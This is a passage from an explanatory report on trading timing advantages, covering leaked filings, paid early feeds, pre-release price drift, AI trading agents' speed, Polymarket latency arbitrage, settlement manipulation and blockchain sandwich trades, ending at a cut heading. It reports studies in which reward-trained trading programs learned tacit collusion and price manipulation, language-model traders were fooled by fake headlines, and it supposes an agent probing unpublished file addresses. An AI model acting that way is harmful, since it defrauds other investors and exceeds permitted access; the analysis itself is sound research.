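Uploaded files can also leak when access to them is properly restricted. US companies send their filings to the SEC through a system called EDGAR, and can submit a test version first to check that it processes correctly. Some companies put real, unpublished earnings in their tests. The SEC (2019) alleged that one of the newswire hackers broke into EDGAR in 2016 and took these files. Traders used them before at least 157 earnings releases between May and October of that year and made at least $4.1 million, or about $26,000 per release. Several traders settled with the SEC in 2020 (*Foreign National and American Trader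 Settle Fraud Charges in Edgar Hacking Case*, 2020; *Three Traders Settle Fraud Charges in Edgar Hacking Case*, 2020).

### Copies that arrive at different times

EDGAR also gave some investors an advantage without any hacking. Until at least late 2014, an SEC contractor sent new filings to about 40 paying subscribers before the filings appeared on the public website. Fortune (2014) put the price at about $1,500 a month. The subscribers included news services and companies that supply data to traders.

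In *How Quickly Do Markets Learn?*, Jackson, Jiang and Mitts (2015) used the delay as a natural experiment because its length varied largely at random, from a few seconds to several minutes. Their sample was 42,619 filings by publicly traded companies from June to October 2014. Only 3,394 of them had a trade in the company's shares between the early copy and the public one. The median delay was 151 seconds for those filings and 22 seconds for the rest, so many early copies were probably useless to traders because the head start was too short or the shares hardly traded.

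When the delay was long enough, every 100 seconds was worth six to nine basis points, or $600 to $900 on a $1 million position before trading costs. The gains were much larger on the 576 filings in the study that moved the share price by more than 2% by the next day's close.

Prices took five or six minutes to reflect even half of a filing's effect, perhaps partly because traders needed time to read the documents. But prices also moved faster when traders could expect a short delay, regardless of its actual length. Jackson and colleagues therefore think informed traders deliberately spread their orders over the time they expected to have.

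The public may have lost money even after a filing appeared on the website. When the delay exceeded 100 seconds, 20% to 30% of the price movement after public release reversed over the next four days. Investors who did not know that others had already traded on the filing seem to have treated it as fresh news and pushed the price too far.

A second study, *Run EDGAR Run* (Rogers, Skinner and Zechman, 2017), looked only at filings in which company insiders disclose their own share trades. It found that subscribers received most of these filings before the public did and had an economically significant trading advantage. Prices, volumes and spreads began to move about 30 seconds before the filings reached the SEC's website, according to Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #31*. After the Wall Street Journal exposed the delay in October 2014, the SEC's chair promised Congress that the public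 would soon get filings first. By April 2015, when Jackson and colleagues wrote, the gap had shrunk sharply but had not disappeared.

Broadcasts create similar gaps. The Bank of England holds press conferences half an hour after publishing its main reports, and traders listen for hints about future interest rates. An audio-only stream tends to reach them sooner than video. In 2019, the Bank discovered that Encoded Media, the company it paid to stream the video, had been supplying an audio feed to subscribers of an affiliated company, Statisma News. Access cost £2,500 to £5,000 per press conference on top of a subscription, according to Funds Europe (2019).

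The Bank of England's (2020) internal review concluded that a contractor had probably installed the equipment in 2017 and then asked Bank staff to make sure it was active during press conferences. In its first statement, the Bank of England (2019) dated the misuse to earlier in 2019. But the review found that an outsider had made a specific allegation about the feed in late 2018, and that staff had not fully investigated it because they wrongly believed such misuse was impossible.

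The review does not estimate the head start or anyone's profits. The head start was probably several seconds, since internet video often lags by about that much. The Bank barred the supplier and referred the matter to the Financial Conduct Authority (Fortune, 2019). It also began setting up its own fast audio feed that anyone could use.

The clearest case of a publisher's partner selling early access involves the University of Michigan's consumer survey. From 2007 until July 2013, the data company Thomson Reuters sent the results to a small group of paying clients through a high-speed feed two seconds before its other clients received them. It suspended the practice at the request of New York's attorney general.

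Those clients needed far less than two seconds. *Early peek advantage?* (Hu, Pan and Wang, 2017) found that the price finished adjusting in less than 200 milliseconds. A trading algorithm can compare the survey's result, a single number, with the forecast almost instantly, whereas a company filing can take minutes to digest. An AI agent might have profited from the filings, but it would have been too slow to profit from the survey.

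Hu and colleagues also found that everyone who traded after the two seconds did so at a fully adjusted price. *Tiered Information Disclosure* confirms that fast traders profited from the two-second lead. The early clients' gains came mainly from traders whose quotes were still in the market during those first 200 milliseconds. As with sniping, other investors bear part of the cost through wider spreads, which weakens the argument that the arrangement left the general public unharmed.

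### Prices that move before official statistics

The known cases are presumably only some of the leaks. Economists therefore also look for signs of early trading in prices. Kurov and colleagues studied 30 US announcements, using second-by-second prices of futures on the S&P 500 and on ten-year government bonds from January 2008 to March 2014. For every release they calculated how far the result differed from expectations:

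surprise = (published figure − median forecast) / σ

The median forecast comes from Bloomberg's survey of professional forecasters, and σ is the standard deviation of the gap between forecast and result for that type of announcement. Dividing by σ makes a surprise in home sales comparable to one in jobs. If prices tend to move in the direction of the surprise before the release, some traders must have known the figure or predicted it better than the median forecaster.

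Of the 20 announcements that moved markets, nine showed such a drift. It began about 30 minutes before the release and accounted for about 40% of the total price change on average. Kurov and colleagues estimated the profits by multiplying the average price gain by the volume of trading in the right direction. They arrived at $95 million in stock futures and $89 million in bond futures, or about $30 million a year combined.

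Leakage is one explanation. Federal agencies must follow strict security rules for their main statistics, while private publishers such as trade associations do not. Drift appeared in five of the seven announcements from publishers outside those rules but in only four of the 13 inside them. The sample is small, though, and a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in ten even if drift had nothing to do with the rules. Drift also appeared in two of the four announcements that no journalist saw early, so leaks from embargoed copies can't explain all of it.

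Better forecasting could produce the same pattern. Some traders pay for their own surveys or collect data that others lack, and some may make better use of public data. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Drives Informed Trading Before Public Releases?* (2016) describes a way to predict surprises using only information that was public before the announcement. Its predictions were related to the early price movements, which suggests that at least some of those movements come from skillful forecasting.

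Trading just before a release looks suspicious because a good forecaster could trade hours earlier, but forecasters also have innocent reasons to wait. Waiting reduces the risk that unrelated news will move the price against them. All four announcements that showed drift in stock futures came out at 10:00, and trading volume in those futures jumps at 9:30, when the stock market opens. The higher volume makes large orders cheaper and less conspicuous, whether the trader has a stolen number or a good forecast.

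The drift was also negligible between 2003 and 2007. Both release procedures and computing power changed after that, so the later increase could reflect leaks or better forecasting. An earlier study by Bernile and colleagues, covering 1997 to 2013, found signs of informed trading before the US central bank's interest-rate decisions but not before jobs, inflation or GDP figures. The drift is good evidence that some traders knew more than the consensus forecast, but weak evidence that they obtained the figures improperly. The statistical methods that surveillance teams use to detect early trading have the same limitation.

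### What each kind of early access requires

A program that kept checking was enough to find the OBR's forecast. The early copies of company filings were almost as exposed. They went to subscribers but also appeared on an SEC file server that outsiders could reach, although few people seem to have watched it. After newspapers reported the delay, Jackson and colleagues often could not connect because the server had reached its limit of 50 connections.

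Checking a page once a minute for a day takes 1,440 requests and costs almost nothing. A script of a few lines can do it, and the OBR's logs contain no sign of an AI agent. An agent could cheaply run the same checks, decide which of many publishers are worth watching, and read a long forecast as soon as it appears. The ability to read the forecast may matter most, because a person who finds it still has to work out what is new in it.

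The Michigan survey's early clients needed a subscription and very fast computers. Customers of the Bank of England audio feed needed only money, and some companies advertised fast access on social media. But the supplier needed a contractor with equipment inside the Bank. An AI agent with a budget for data could buy such a feed without knowing that the seller had no right to offer it.

Newswires and EDGAR's test filings were behind access controls, so the thieves had to break in, which is a crime even if nobody trades afterwards. The Budget tax leak required a human source, as would most leaks from a lock-up room. An outside agent that only checks public pages would find none of this material.

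Repeatedly checking for an unpublished file also leaves a record. For about 20 hours before the OBR uploaded its forecast, someone's program kept requesting the file, which did not yet exist. The delivery network logged these requests, but the OBR did not own the logs and had to ask its hosting company for them afterwards. The NCSC now recommends that publishers monitor their sites during a release so that they can act quickly if a file becomes accessible too soon.

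## How an AI agent could find and use a timing advantage

An AI agent could think of guessing the web address of an unpublished forecast, as someone apparently did with the OBR's, and write a script to check that address. But it reacts slowly, which limits the timing advantages it can use directly.

### Response times in 2026

A small language model on a current Nvidia processor takes 1.68 seconds on average to reason through a financial question, according to *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026), a report from the chip company Exstill. That is more than 8,000 times as long as races on the London Stock Exchange, which lasted about 200 microseconds.

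Larger models usually take longer to respond. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash took an average of 10.55 seconds in a negotiation game, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro took more than 40 seconds. Both models are now old, but the trade-off between speed and depth remains. Response times also vary with how busy the provider is. *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025) found that one large model took anywhere from 6.5 to 450 seconds, although paying for priority reduced the variation.

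Systems in which several agents confer are slower still. In TradingAgents, a popular free design, AI "analysts", "researchers" and "risk managers" debate each trade. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) measured a typical delay of more than 240 seconds with TradingAgents' fastest settings.

Exstill has designed a chip that it expects to cut the 1.68 seconds to 44 milliseconds, but has not built it. Even 44 milliseconds is about eleven times as long as a signal takes to travel from Chicago to New York. The chip would take less time to give a one-word answer. Exstill estimates that it could screen a message for unsafe content in a millisecond or less, and deciding whether a headline is good or bad for a share is a similar task. An agent that fast would still lose to London's six fastest firms, but it might beat some of the slower ones, whose attempts to cancel stale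 quotes often arrived within three milliseconds of the start of a race.

Speed already matters when language models compete with each other. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trading simulation that gives every model the same market data once a second and offers better prices to those that answer sooner. Adjusting a model's size and numerical precision to balance speed against accuracy raised its daily yield by up to 26.52%. The smallest models answered quickly but misread the market, which cancelled out their speed advantage. The paper calls this high-frequency trading, but it compares language models only with each other, so it doesn't show that any of them could beat a conventional trading algorithm.

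### Writing fast code

An agent can get around its own slowness by writing a program that trades without it. The agent would use market data, the venue's rules and a goal to write a trading algorithm that runs until the agent revises it. It could spend an hour on the code, because only the finished program has to react quickly to prices. *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes two related designs. In one, a fast component makes routine decisions and passes difficult ones to a slower model. The other uses a small, fast model trained to imitate a large one.

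Current agents can write such programs, but there is little evidence about how the programs perform in real markets. Wang and Saxena examined the published code of seven academic trading agents. Two run code that the model itself wrote, but none of the seven contains code to send orders to a broker.

A small test suggests why it may help to leave the trading to simple rules. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed four events from the prediction market Kalshi, where contracts pay a fixed sum if a stated event occurs. A small OpenAI model making trading decisions every five minutes lost 2.77% of its money. A textbook rule gained 1.67% by buying when a price fell unusually far below its recent average and selling when it rose unusually far above. Random trades lost 0.13%. The model was weak even for its time, and nearly all of the rule's profit came from one Bitcoin event,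 so the result is weak evidence of what a current agent could do.

The agent also needs a realistic way to test its code. Ordinary market data omit the messages of traders who lost a race, so a program can look profitable on historical data even if its orders would have arrived too late every time. Simulators can also give misleading results. *Testing replication for an agent-based model of market fragmentation and latency arbitrage* (2026) rebuilt an older simulation of an arbitrageur who exploits delays between markets. Even in the closest version, the arbitrageur earned 18% to 26% more than in the original. Its profit depended heavily on how well the other simulated traders used their information. An agent that tunes its code in such a simulator may learn to exploit assumptions that don't hold in any real market.

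Good code alone does not give an AI agent a server beside the exchange's computers or a direct data feed. A bank's agent may have access to both, but a retail customer's agent almost certainly has neither.

### Searching for slow prices

An agent can look for markets where other traders react slowly, instead of trying to be faster itself. It would compare prices for the same asset across many venues and list the venues whose prices regularly lag behind the others. A simple script can compare prices too, but an agent can also read each venue's rules and recognise that two differently worded contracts cover the same event. Bots already exploit prices that are slow to update on prediction markets and blockchains.

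A price gap is worth trading only if the gap remaining when the order arrives exceeds the fees. In the fee schedule that Arora and Malpani used, a trader who accepts someone else's offer pays 7% × price × (1 − price) per contract, with the price in dollars. At 50 cents, that is 1.75 cents. Buying and then selling at around that price costs about 3.5 cents in fees, so an agent that trades on a three-cent gap this way loses about half a cent per contract.

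The delay may also be in the agent's own data. If its feed from one venue is two seconds late, that venue will seem slow even though its prices are current. Or the venue's price may differ from prices elsewhere for a good reason, such as a suspension of withdrawals.

No large study has tested how well agents search across venues. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 accounts in which language-model agents traded real money for 21 days, making 7.5 million model calls. Each account averaged about one call every 14 minutes, too slow to catch a brief gap. The agents could also trade only 12 cryptocurrency tokens in a single market.

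### Reading the news first

Language models have their clearest advantage when the news is a long document. To judge which way the price should move and by how much, an agent needs the text and some idea of what the market expected. In 2014, share prices took five or six minutes to reflect half the effect of a company filing. A model that read the filing in ten seconds would have had most of that time left to trade, whereas TradingAgents would have spent at least four minutes debating. Prices presumably adjust faster now.

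The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile* (2024) offers some evidence of this. It compares how US share prices had moved 15 seconds after the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, published its meeting minutes with how they had moved after 15 minutes. Before 2017 the two movements seemed unrelated, but since then they have more often been in the same direction. Nobody can read the minutes in 15 seconds, so programs are probably reading them.

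The IMF links this change to the arrival of language models, but the timing doesn't fit well. Researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's models, in 2017, and few traders could have been using it that year. Older programs that count positive and negative words could have caused the same change. The comparison also doesn't show who traded or whether they made money.

Lopez-Lira and Tang provide more direct evidence. They had language models judge whether news headlines were good or bad for a company, and the answers helped predict its share price. They found that the returns from trading on these predictions shrank as more traders used such models.

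An AI agent that trades on news quickly can also be fooled quickly. Wang and Saxena showed three recent models a fake headline about a company whose shares the models held, and each model sold all its shares. The models did the same when shown the fake press release that cut the market value of Emulex, a US technology company, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. In a simulated market with 400 agents that behaved like these models, one fake headline caused a crash in every run.

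Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs and found none that both records where a report came from and checks it against other sources. Such checks would help, but an agent that waits for a second source may lose the few seconds' lead that made fast reading profitable.

### Learning from rewards

A reward-trained program uses market data and a reward, such as trading profit, to learn by trial and error which order to send in each situation. It might therefore learn to exploit delays even if nobody told it they existed. The best-known research on such unplanned strategies concerns collusion. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which two programs trade a new asset in every period.

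Both programs know exactly what the asset will be worth at the end of the period. Each decides how much to buy or sell, while a "noise trader" adds random orders. A market maker sees only the combined total and sets one price for everyone. Other investors in the market ignore news and buy more when the price is low.

The programs use Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table with an estimated value for every possible order in every situation. A situation consists of the previous price, the previous asset's value and the current asset's value. This gives 3,100 situations with 15 possible orders each, or 46,500 estimates. After each trade, the program updates one of them:

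new estimate = (1 − α) · old estimate + α · (profit + ρ · best estimate in the next situation)

Here α is the weight on the latest experience, set at 0.01, and ρ is the weight on future profits, set at 0.95. Each program usually chooses the order with the highest estimate. It sometimes tries a random one instead, but less often over time. The two programs can't communicate.

Suppose the asset is worth $1 more than its usual price, and each share the programs buy raises the price by one cent. In the model's equations, the two programs would then do as follows:

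| Behaviour | Shares each buys | Price rise | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | 33.3 | 67 cents | $11.11 |
| Acting as a cartel | 25 | 50 cents | $12.50 |

Both can earn 12.5% more by holding back, but each can earn still more by cheating while the other holds back. If one buys 37.5 shares while the other buys 25, the first makes $14.06 and the second only $9.38.

Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each version of the market. When there was little random trading and many investors ignored news, the programs' average profit was about 10% above the competitive level, or about three-quarters of the way from there to the cartel level.

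The researchers then moved the price artificially, as though one program had cheated. After a small movement nothing happened, but after a larger one both programs traded aggressively for about two periods before holding back again, which showed that they had learned to punish cheating. When the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' data, the extra profit disappeared.

When there was a lot of random trading, the programs avoided large orders because of a learning error. If a large order lost heavily through bad luck, the program then underestimated the profit from large orders and rarely tried them again. It corrected overestimates more easily because it kept choosing the orders that looked best. This error, termed "artificial stupidity", nevertheless raised profits above the competitive level.

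A follow-up study, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), describes programs that plan several steps ahead in a market with trend-followers, who buy because prices are rising. When trend-following was strong, the programs learned, without communicating, to jointly push the price away from the asset's value and then profit by unwinding their positions. Goldstein argues in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that regulators may therefore need to stop relying on evidence of communication or intent.

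Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it normally means a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues themselves say there was none. They define collusion by behaviour, as profits above the competitive level combined with an incentive to deviate at the other traders' expense. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, but it would matter if a regulator wanted to punish the behaviour.

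Collusion and this kind of manipulation are different from latency arbitrage. In the collusion study, both programs learn the asset's value at the same time and trade at the same price, so neither benefits from sending an order first. The researchers gave the programs their information advantage, and the programs learned to use it less aggressively. They make money by trading less than they would under competition, rather than by trading sooner than others, as a sniper does.

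It is also unclear how much of this would happen in a real market. The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on a strategy. At one period per second, that would take eight months to 1,600 years, so a firm would have to train them in a simulator. Goldstein argues that the results should carry over because algorithms can't tell a simulation from a real market. That seems too confident, because rivals in a real market change their strategies whether or not the program can tell the difference.

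The results also may not apply to agents built on language models. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) compared Q-learning programs with language models in a simulation where investors decide whether to withdraw money from a fund. The Q-learning programs coordinated well but withdrew too much when there was a risk of default. The language models understood the situation better but coordinated less well because their beliefs differed more.

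### No recorded case of unprompted discovery

No published study appears to have observed an AI agent discovering a timing advantage unprompted. This is only weak evidence that agents can't do it, because the existing tests gave them little chance to. Kang and colleagues' simulator alerts the models to each opportunity, so they don't have to find it. PredictionMarketBench doesn't model latency at all. In the replicated arbitrage simulation, the researchers programmed the arbitrageur's strategy. Experiments that give an agent an inside tip test only whether it will use an advantage it already has.

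Researchers could run a better test cheaply by asking an agent to make money, giving it two price feeds and secretly delaying one of them. If the agent compared the feeds, noticed the delay and traded on it before anyone had mentioned latency, that would count as discovery. Real trading records are harder to interpret because users often write the strategies their agents follow.

### Wider access and shrinking profits

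Cheap agents could give ordinary investors access to strategies that used to require a team of programmers. TradingAgents is free, and more than 100,000 users have starred it on the code-sharing site GitHub. But if thousands of agents look for the same opportunities, the profits may disappear before most of the agents' owners earn anything.

Some experiments support this second view. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a market in which language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. As the models replaced more of these traders, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value. In *LLM Trading* (2025), Henning, Ojha and colleagues had six models compete over an asset with a known value, and the best model finished only about 3% ahead of the worst. In both experiments, though, the agents had good information about the asset's value, which real traders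 have to work out for themselves.

Other studies suggest that competition between agents is less reliable. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that markets of language models approached the competitive price less closely than markets of people did. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), advanced models adapted to trend-following rivals, and their pursuit of profit could make prices more volatile. Pricing errors like these would create new opportunities for other traders.

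Whether a timing advantage lasts as more traders use AI agents probably depends on the type of advantage. In Budish and colleagues' model, competition doesn't reduce the total profit available from sniping (trading against outdated quotes before they can be changed). That profit goes to the firms with the fastest equipment, and cheap agents don't change that. Profits from reading news seem to shrink as more traders use language models, and whatever remains should go to the fastest readers. An investor whose agent uses the same model and news feed as thousands of others will often trade after the price has moved and still pay the fees.

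Wider access seems most likely to matter on small, slow venues. A price gap worth a few pounds a day wouldn't justify a programmer's salary, but it might cover the cost of running an agent, at least until other agents find the same gap.

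## Timing advantages on prediction markets and blockchains

Prediction markets and blockchains are slow enough that ordinary software can act before other traders. Prediction-market contracts usually pay $1 if the event occurs, so a price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60%. Monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket, two of the largest venues, grew from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion by April 2026 (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026, *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*). Insiders have traded on these markets, but many bots there use only public prices.

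Polymarket's customers send orders over the ordinary internet to a central computer, which matches them and then records the trades on a blockchain. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (Cheng, Yang and Zou, 2026) reports that a request to Polymarket took 171 milliseconds on average for the round trip, long enough to fit more than 800 of the races between traders on the London Stock Exchange. Related contracts also have separate order books, and no software links their prices, so traders have to correct each one. The profits are often too small to pay for private cables or custom chips. That may change, since the trading firms Jane Street and Hudson River Trading are now active on Kalshi.

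### A late price on a Bitcoin contract

Polymarket lists contracts that pay $1 if Bitcoin ends a period of five or 15 minutes at or above its starting price, and nothing otherwise. Suppose a five-minute contract has four minutes left and Bitcoin is at its starting price, so the contract costs 50 cents.

1. A large purchase on Binance, the biggest crypto exchange, lifts Bitcoin by $20.
2. A bot that follows Binance recalculates the chance that Bitcoin will finish higher and gets 60%.
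3. On Polymarket, a market maker's offer to sell 100 contracts at 50 cents is still standing.
4. The bot buys all 100 for $50.
5. Market makers raise their prices to about 60 cents. The bot can sell at the new price or wait for the contract to settle.

The 60% figure comes from treating Bitcoin's price changes over four minutes as normally distributed with a standard deviation of $80, which is plausible when Bitcoin costs about $60,000. After a $20 rise, the chance of finishing higher is Φ(20/80), or about 0.60, where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. The standard deviation is proportional to the square root of the remaining time, so with 15 seconds left it would be $20, and a $5 rise would give the same 60% chance.

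The 100 contracts pay $60 on average, so the bot's expected profit is $10 before fees. Polymarket charges takers, the traders who accept an offer already in the book, by the same formula as in Arora and Malpani's test, with a rate of 7% for crypto markets. The bot pays a fee of 100 × 0.07 × 0.5 × 0.5 = $1.75, which leaves an expected profit of $8.25. The fee is 1.75 cents per contract, so the bot breaks even when the price lags the true chance by that amount, which in this example takes a $3.50 rise in Bitcoin. If the bot sells at 60 cents by accepting someone's bid, it pays another $1.68 in fees and keeps $6.57. These rates applied until November 20, 2026, when Polymarket was due to change them.

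The bot also runs a risk that a sniper in New York doesn't, because the contract settles on a figure from Chainlink, which combines prices from many exchanges, rather than on Binance's price. Dai and colleagues found that Binance's price was usually within about 2.5 basis points of Chainlink's, but ended on the winning side only about 85% of the time.

*OpenMarket* (Young, 2026) examines how long old prices last, using side-by-side recordings of Binance and Polymarket's 15-minute contracts from between February and May 2026. Bitcoin moved by at least 5 basis points within a second 15,148 times. In 4,272 of these cases, Polymarket's best bid moved in the matching direction within two seconds, after a median of 347 milliseconds. A script on a rented server can react in that time, but a language model that needs 1.68 seconds to answer cannot. The median excludes the 72% of moves that had no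 matching response within two seconds. Some of the matches may be coincidences, because these bids change constantly.

Young had built the system to trade on Binance's price movements, but the delay alone was not enough to make it profitable. A statistical model with 43 inputs predicted the contracts' outcomes slightly less accurately than Polymarket's own prices. In simulated trading with realistic costs, it lost an average of about 12% of the stake per attempt. This doesn't rule out profits for a simpler and faster bot, because forecasting an outcome is harder than trading against a stale quote.

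### Fees and a speed bump

Polymarket charged no fees on its short-term crypto contracts until January 7, 2026, so traders could profit from even a very small lag. It then began charging takers in the 15-minute markets. Chepkova (2026) reports in *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets* that the fee is up to 3.15% of the price of a 50-cent contract, or about 1.6 cents. The fee is highest at 50 cents, where the bots were most active, and Polymarket passes part of it to market makers. Chepkova writes that the fee exceeds the typical profit from latency arbitrage, but gives no data on those profits.

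There is little evidence that the fees reduced snipers' profits. *Faster, Shorter, More Automated* (Armani, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain data company Dune, shows that weekly trading in the 15-minute contracts rose to $292 million by February, after the fees began. *Polymarket Fee Rollout* (pineanalytics) describes the early impact on trading volume as modest. But volume could hold up even if snipers earned less, and no published study appears to compare their profits before and after the fees began.

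Young found the 347-millisecond delay in the months after the fees began, so prices still did not adjust instantly. The fees should deter bots from chasing the smallest gaps, but a small move in Bitcoin can open a gap much larger than the fee. In the earlier example, a rise of 5 basis points, or about $30 when Bitcoin costs $60,000, would raise the true chance to about 65% and leave a 50-cent quote 15 cents too low.

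Polymarket also delays takers' orders. *Polymarket Locks Taker Orders to Curb Automated Gaming* (2026) reports that since June 5, traders in its up-or-down markets have been unable to cancel an order during a 250-millisecond delay. This prevents a bot from sending an order, watching Binance during the delay and canceling if Bitcoin falls back.

Market makers can use the delay to remove stale quotes. If they still take 347 milliseconds to react, a bot has less than 100 milliseconds to notice the move and get its order to Polymarket. The slowest bots would drop out first, leaving the remaining profit to faster ones. The rules can also change without warning. Traders quoted in an article on the crypto exchange MEXC's website noticed that an earlier 500-millisecond delay had disappeared without an announcement.

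### Who the bots are

Automated accounts did 55% of the trading in five-minute contracts, 62% in 15-minute contracts, 45% in hourly contracts and 31% in contracts lasting four hours or more, according to Armani. In the five-minute markets, 6,189 automated addresses made 56 million trades, or about 9,000 each, while the 43,898 casual addresses made fewer than four each.

Armani classified addresses by their behaviour between February 15 and March 15, 2026. A "heavy bot" made at least 10,000 trades on at least 20 days and in 20 or more different hours of the day. An "active bot" made at least 1,000 trades on at least 10 days. The count covers only takers, so it leaves out market makers' waiting orders, many of which presumably also come from programs.

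The method can also mistake people for bots. Polymarket has 231 registered partner applications, and some let users bet on Bitcoin with one tap in the messaging app Telegram. Armani acknowledges that these trades look the same as fully automated ones. But addresses with 100 or more trades that did not meet the bot thresholds made up another 40% of five-minute volume, and some of those probably run software too.

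None of these categories identifies AI agents. A blockchain records an address, a price and a time, but not whether the order came from a fixed rule, a language model or a script that a language model wrote. Frequent trading may also be a poor sign of an agent. The language-model accounts in the 21-day study described earlier made one model call about every 14 minutes, or roughly 3,100 in 30 days. If such an agent traded on fewer than a third of its calls, it would not count as an active bot. The 55–62% therefore measures how much of the trading is probably automated, not how much involves AI agents.

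Stories of spectacular profits are even weaker evidence. Chepkova mentions a wallet (a blockchain account) that made thousands of trades in a month with an extremely high success rate, but doesn't identify it. A success rate means little without the prices, because a trader who buys contracts at 98 cents should win 98% of the time just to break even. The owner of a wallet with a verifiable profit may also have lost more through another wallet or on Binance. The wallet's trading record wouldn't show that an AI agent made the decisions, either.

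### Prices that do not add up

Some prediction-market profits require no news. A "yes" contract and a "no" contract on the same question together pay $1 whatever the outcome. If "yes" costs 45 cents and "no" costs 52, a trader can buy both for 97 cents and gain three cents.

Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, estimate that traders made about $40 million from inconsistent prices within and between Polymarket markets from April 2024 to April 2025. For example, a bet that a team will win by two goals shouldn't be priced higher than a bet that it will win at all. The researchers used language models to find logically linked markets, and an AI agent could run the same search.

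These trades only require comparing displayed prices, unlike latency arbitrage, in which a trader must learn of a change in the outside world before the owner of a quote reacts. Speed still helps against rivals who have noticed the same inconsistency, and it reduces the risk of completing one purchase but missing the other.

*Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) reports only $1.12 million in arbitrage profit from linked markets with several possible outcomes, listed through the end of 2025. All but $32,000 came from trades that used a Polymarket conversion tool. In a race between A, B and C, "no" on A plus "no" on B always pays the same as $1 plus "yes" on C. The tool immediately swaps the two "no" positions for $1 and "yes" on C, so the trader gets most of the money back without waiting for the result.

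Gebele and colleagues counted a conversion only if they could match it to purchases made in roughly the previous ten seconds, and they covered fewer kinds of inconsistency. The $40 million figure may therefore still be right, but the 36-fold difference shows how much such totals depend on what researchers count.

Cheng and colleagues looked for inconsistencies during 173 NBA games in February and March 2026. In 75 million order book snapshots, they found only seven usable cases during play in which the two sides of one contract had inconsistent prices. The median duration was 3.6 seconds, but this mostly reflects the speed of their program, which needed 3.6 to 5.5 seconds to check every market once. It would often have missed a gap that lasted a tenth of a second, and would have recorded any it caught as lasting several seconds. Seven cases are also too few for a reliable median.

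Comparing contracts on who would win with contracts on the winning margin revealed another 290 cases. These lasted a median of 16 seconds, mostly near the end of games, when one basket can change the odds sharply and one price may adjust before the other. Many language models can respond within 16 seconds. But a trader who put up to $100 into every case would have made $560 in total, or about $1.93 per case, because few contracts were on offer at the wrong price.

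Polymarket charged no trading fees on NBA contracts at the time, but its fee formula later used a rate of 5% for sports. Under that formula, the fees on the two purchases would exceed the median gain of about 1% unless one of the contracts cost more than about 89 cents.

### Moving the settlement price

Until August 2026, Polymarket settled its five-minute Bitcoin contracts on a single Chainlink price at closing. Someone who held "up" contracts could buy Bitcoin on Binance in the last few seconds and push the price high enough for the contracts to win. This is manipulation, because the trader causes the price change instead of reacting to it early.

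Dai and colleagues found that after the contract launched in February 2026, net order flow on Binance (the imbalance between buying and selling) was about 50% larger in the ten seconds before each close. Prices partly reversed within the next ten seconds, which suggests that many of these orders did not reflect real news.

They treated the tenth of contracts with the most unusual late trading as manipulated. In those contracts, a side with at least a 90% chance of winning lost 34% of the time when the late orders ran against it, compared with 1% normally. That comparison is less convincing than the reversals because large late orders would cause upsets whatever their motive.

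The study identified 821 wallets as likely manipulators, which together gained $8.2 million in the suspicious contracts. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the same contracts. Because the study selected wallets by profit, the 821 may include latency bots that merely detected the late price moves on Binance first.

In August, Polymarket began settling contracts on an average price, which from August 14 covered the final 60 seconds. Pushing the price during the last ten seconds then moved the settlement price only a sixth as far. The late surge in orders largely disappeared. For the 79 days before the switch, the researchers identified 921 wallets that had made $7.4 million on suspicious contracts. The same wallets made $8,000 in an equally long period afterwards. Their profits would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, because the researchers had selected past winners, but luck alone is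 unlikely to explain such a large drop.

### Trading ahead of pending transactions

On a blockchain, traders can often see a trade before it takes effect. A transaction on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, normally spreads across a network of computers and waits in a public pool. About every 12 seconds, a computer called a validator adds a new block of transactions, and the order of transactions within the block determines which trade happens first. What people can gain by inserting, reordering or excluding transactions is called "maximal extractable value", or MEV.

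A common method is the sandwich, in which a bot buys just before another user and sells just after. Many tokens trade against an automated pool that sets its price by keeping the product of its two holdings constant. Suppose a pool holds 10,000 tokens and $100,000, and a user sends an order to spend $10,000 on tokens. Ignoring fees, the user would normally receive 909 tokens. A bot sees the pending order and arranges this sequence:

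| Order in the block | Pays | Receives |
|---|---|---|
| Bot buys | $5,000 | 476 tokens |
| User buys | $10,000 | 828 tokens |
| Bot sells | 476 tokens | $5,971 |

The bot gains $971, and the user gets 81 fewer tokens. Users can protect themselves by setting a minimum number of tokens, but this trade would still go through if the user had accepted up to 10% fewer than expected. The bot has to pay for its place in the block, and competition between bots can pass much of the profit to validators. Users can avoid most of this risk by sending orders through a private channel.

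The bot needs no private information, because anyone can read the public pool of pending transactions. It may have several seconds before the next block, so it doesn't need microsecond speed. A language model might respond in time, but the calculation is simple arithmetic, so a conventional program would be cheaper and more reliable. An AI agent would more plausibly write such a program, or search for flaws in the software that assembles the blocks.

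### The Peraire-Bueno case

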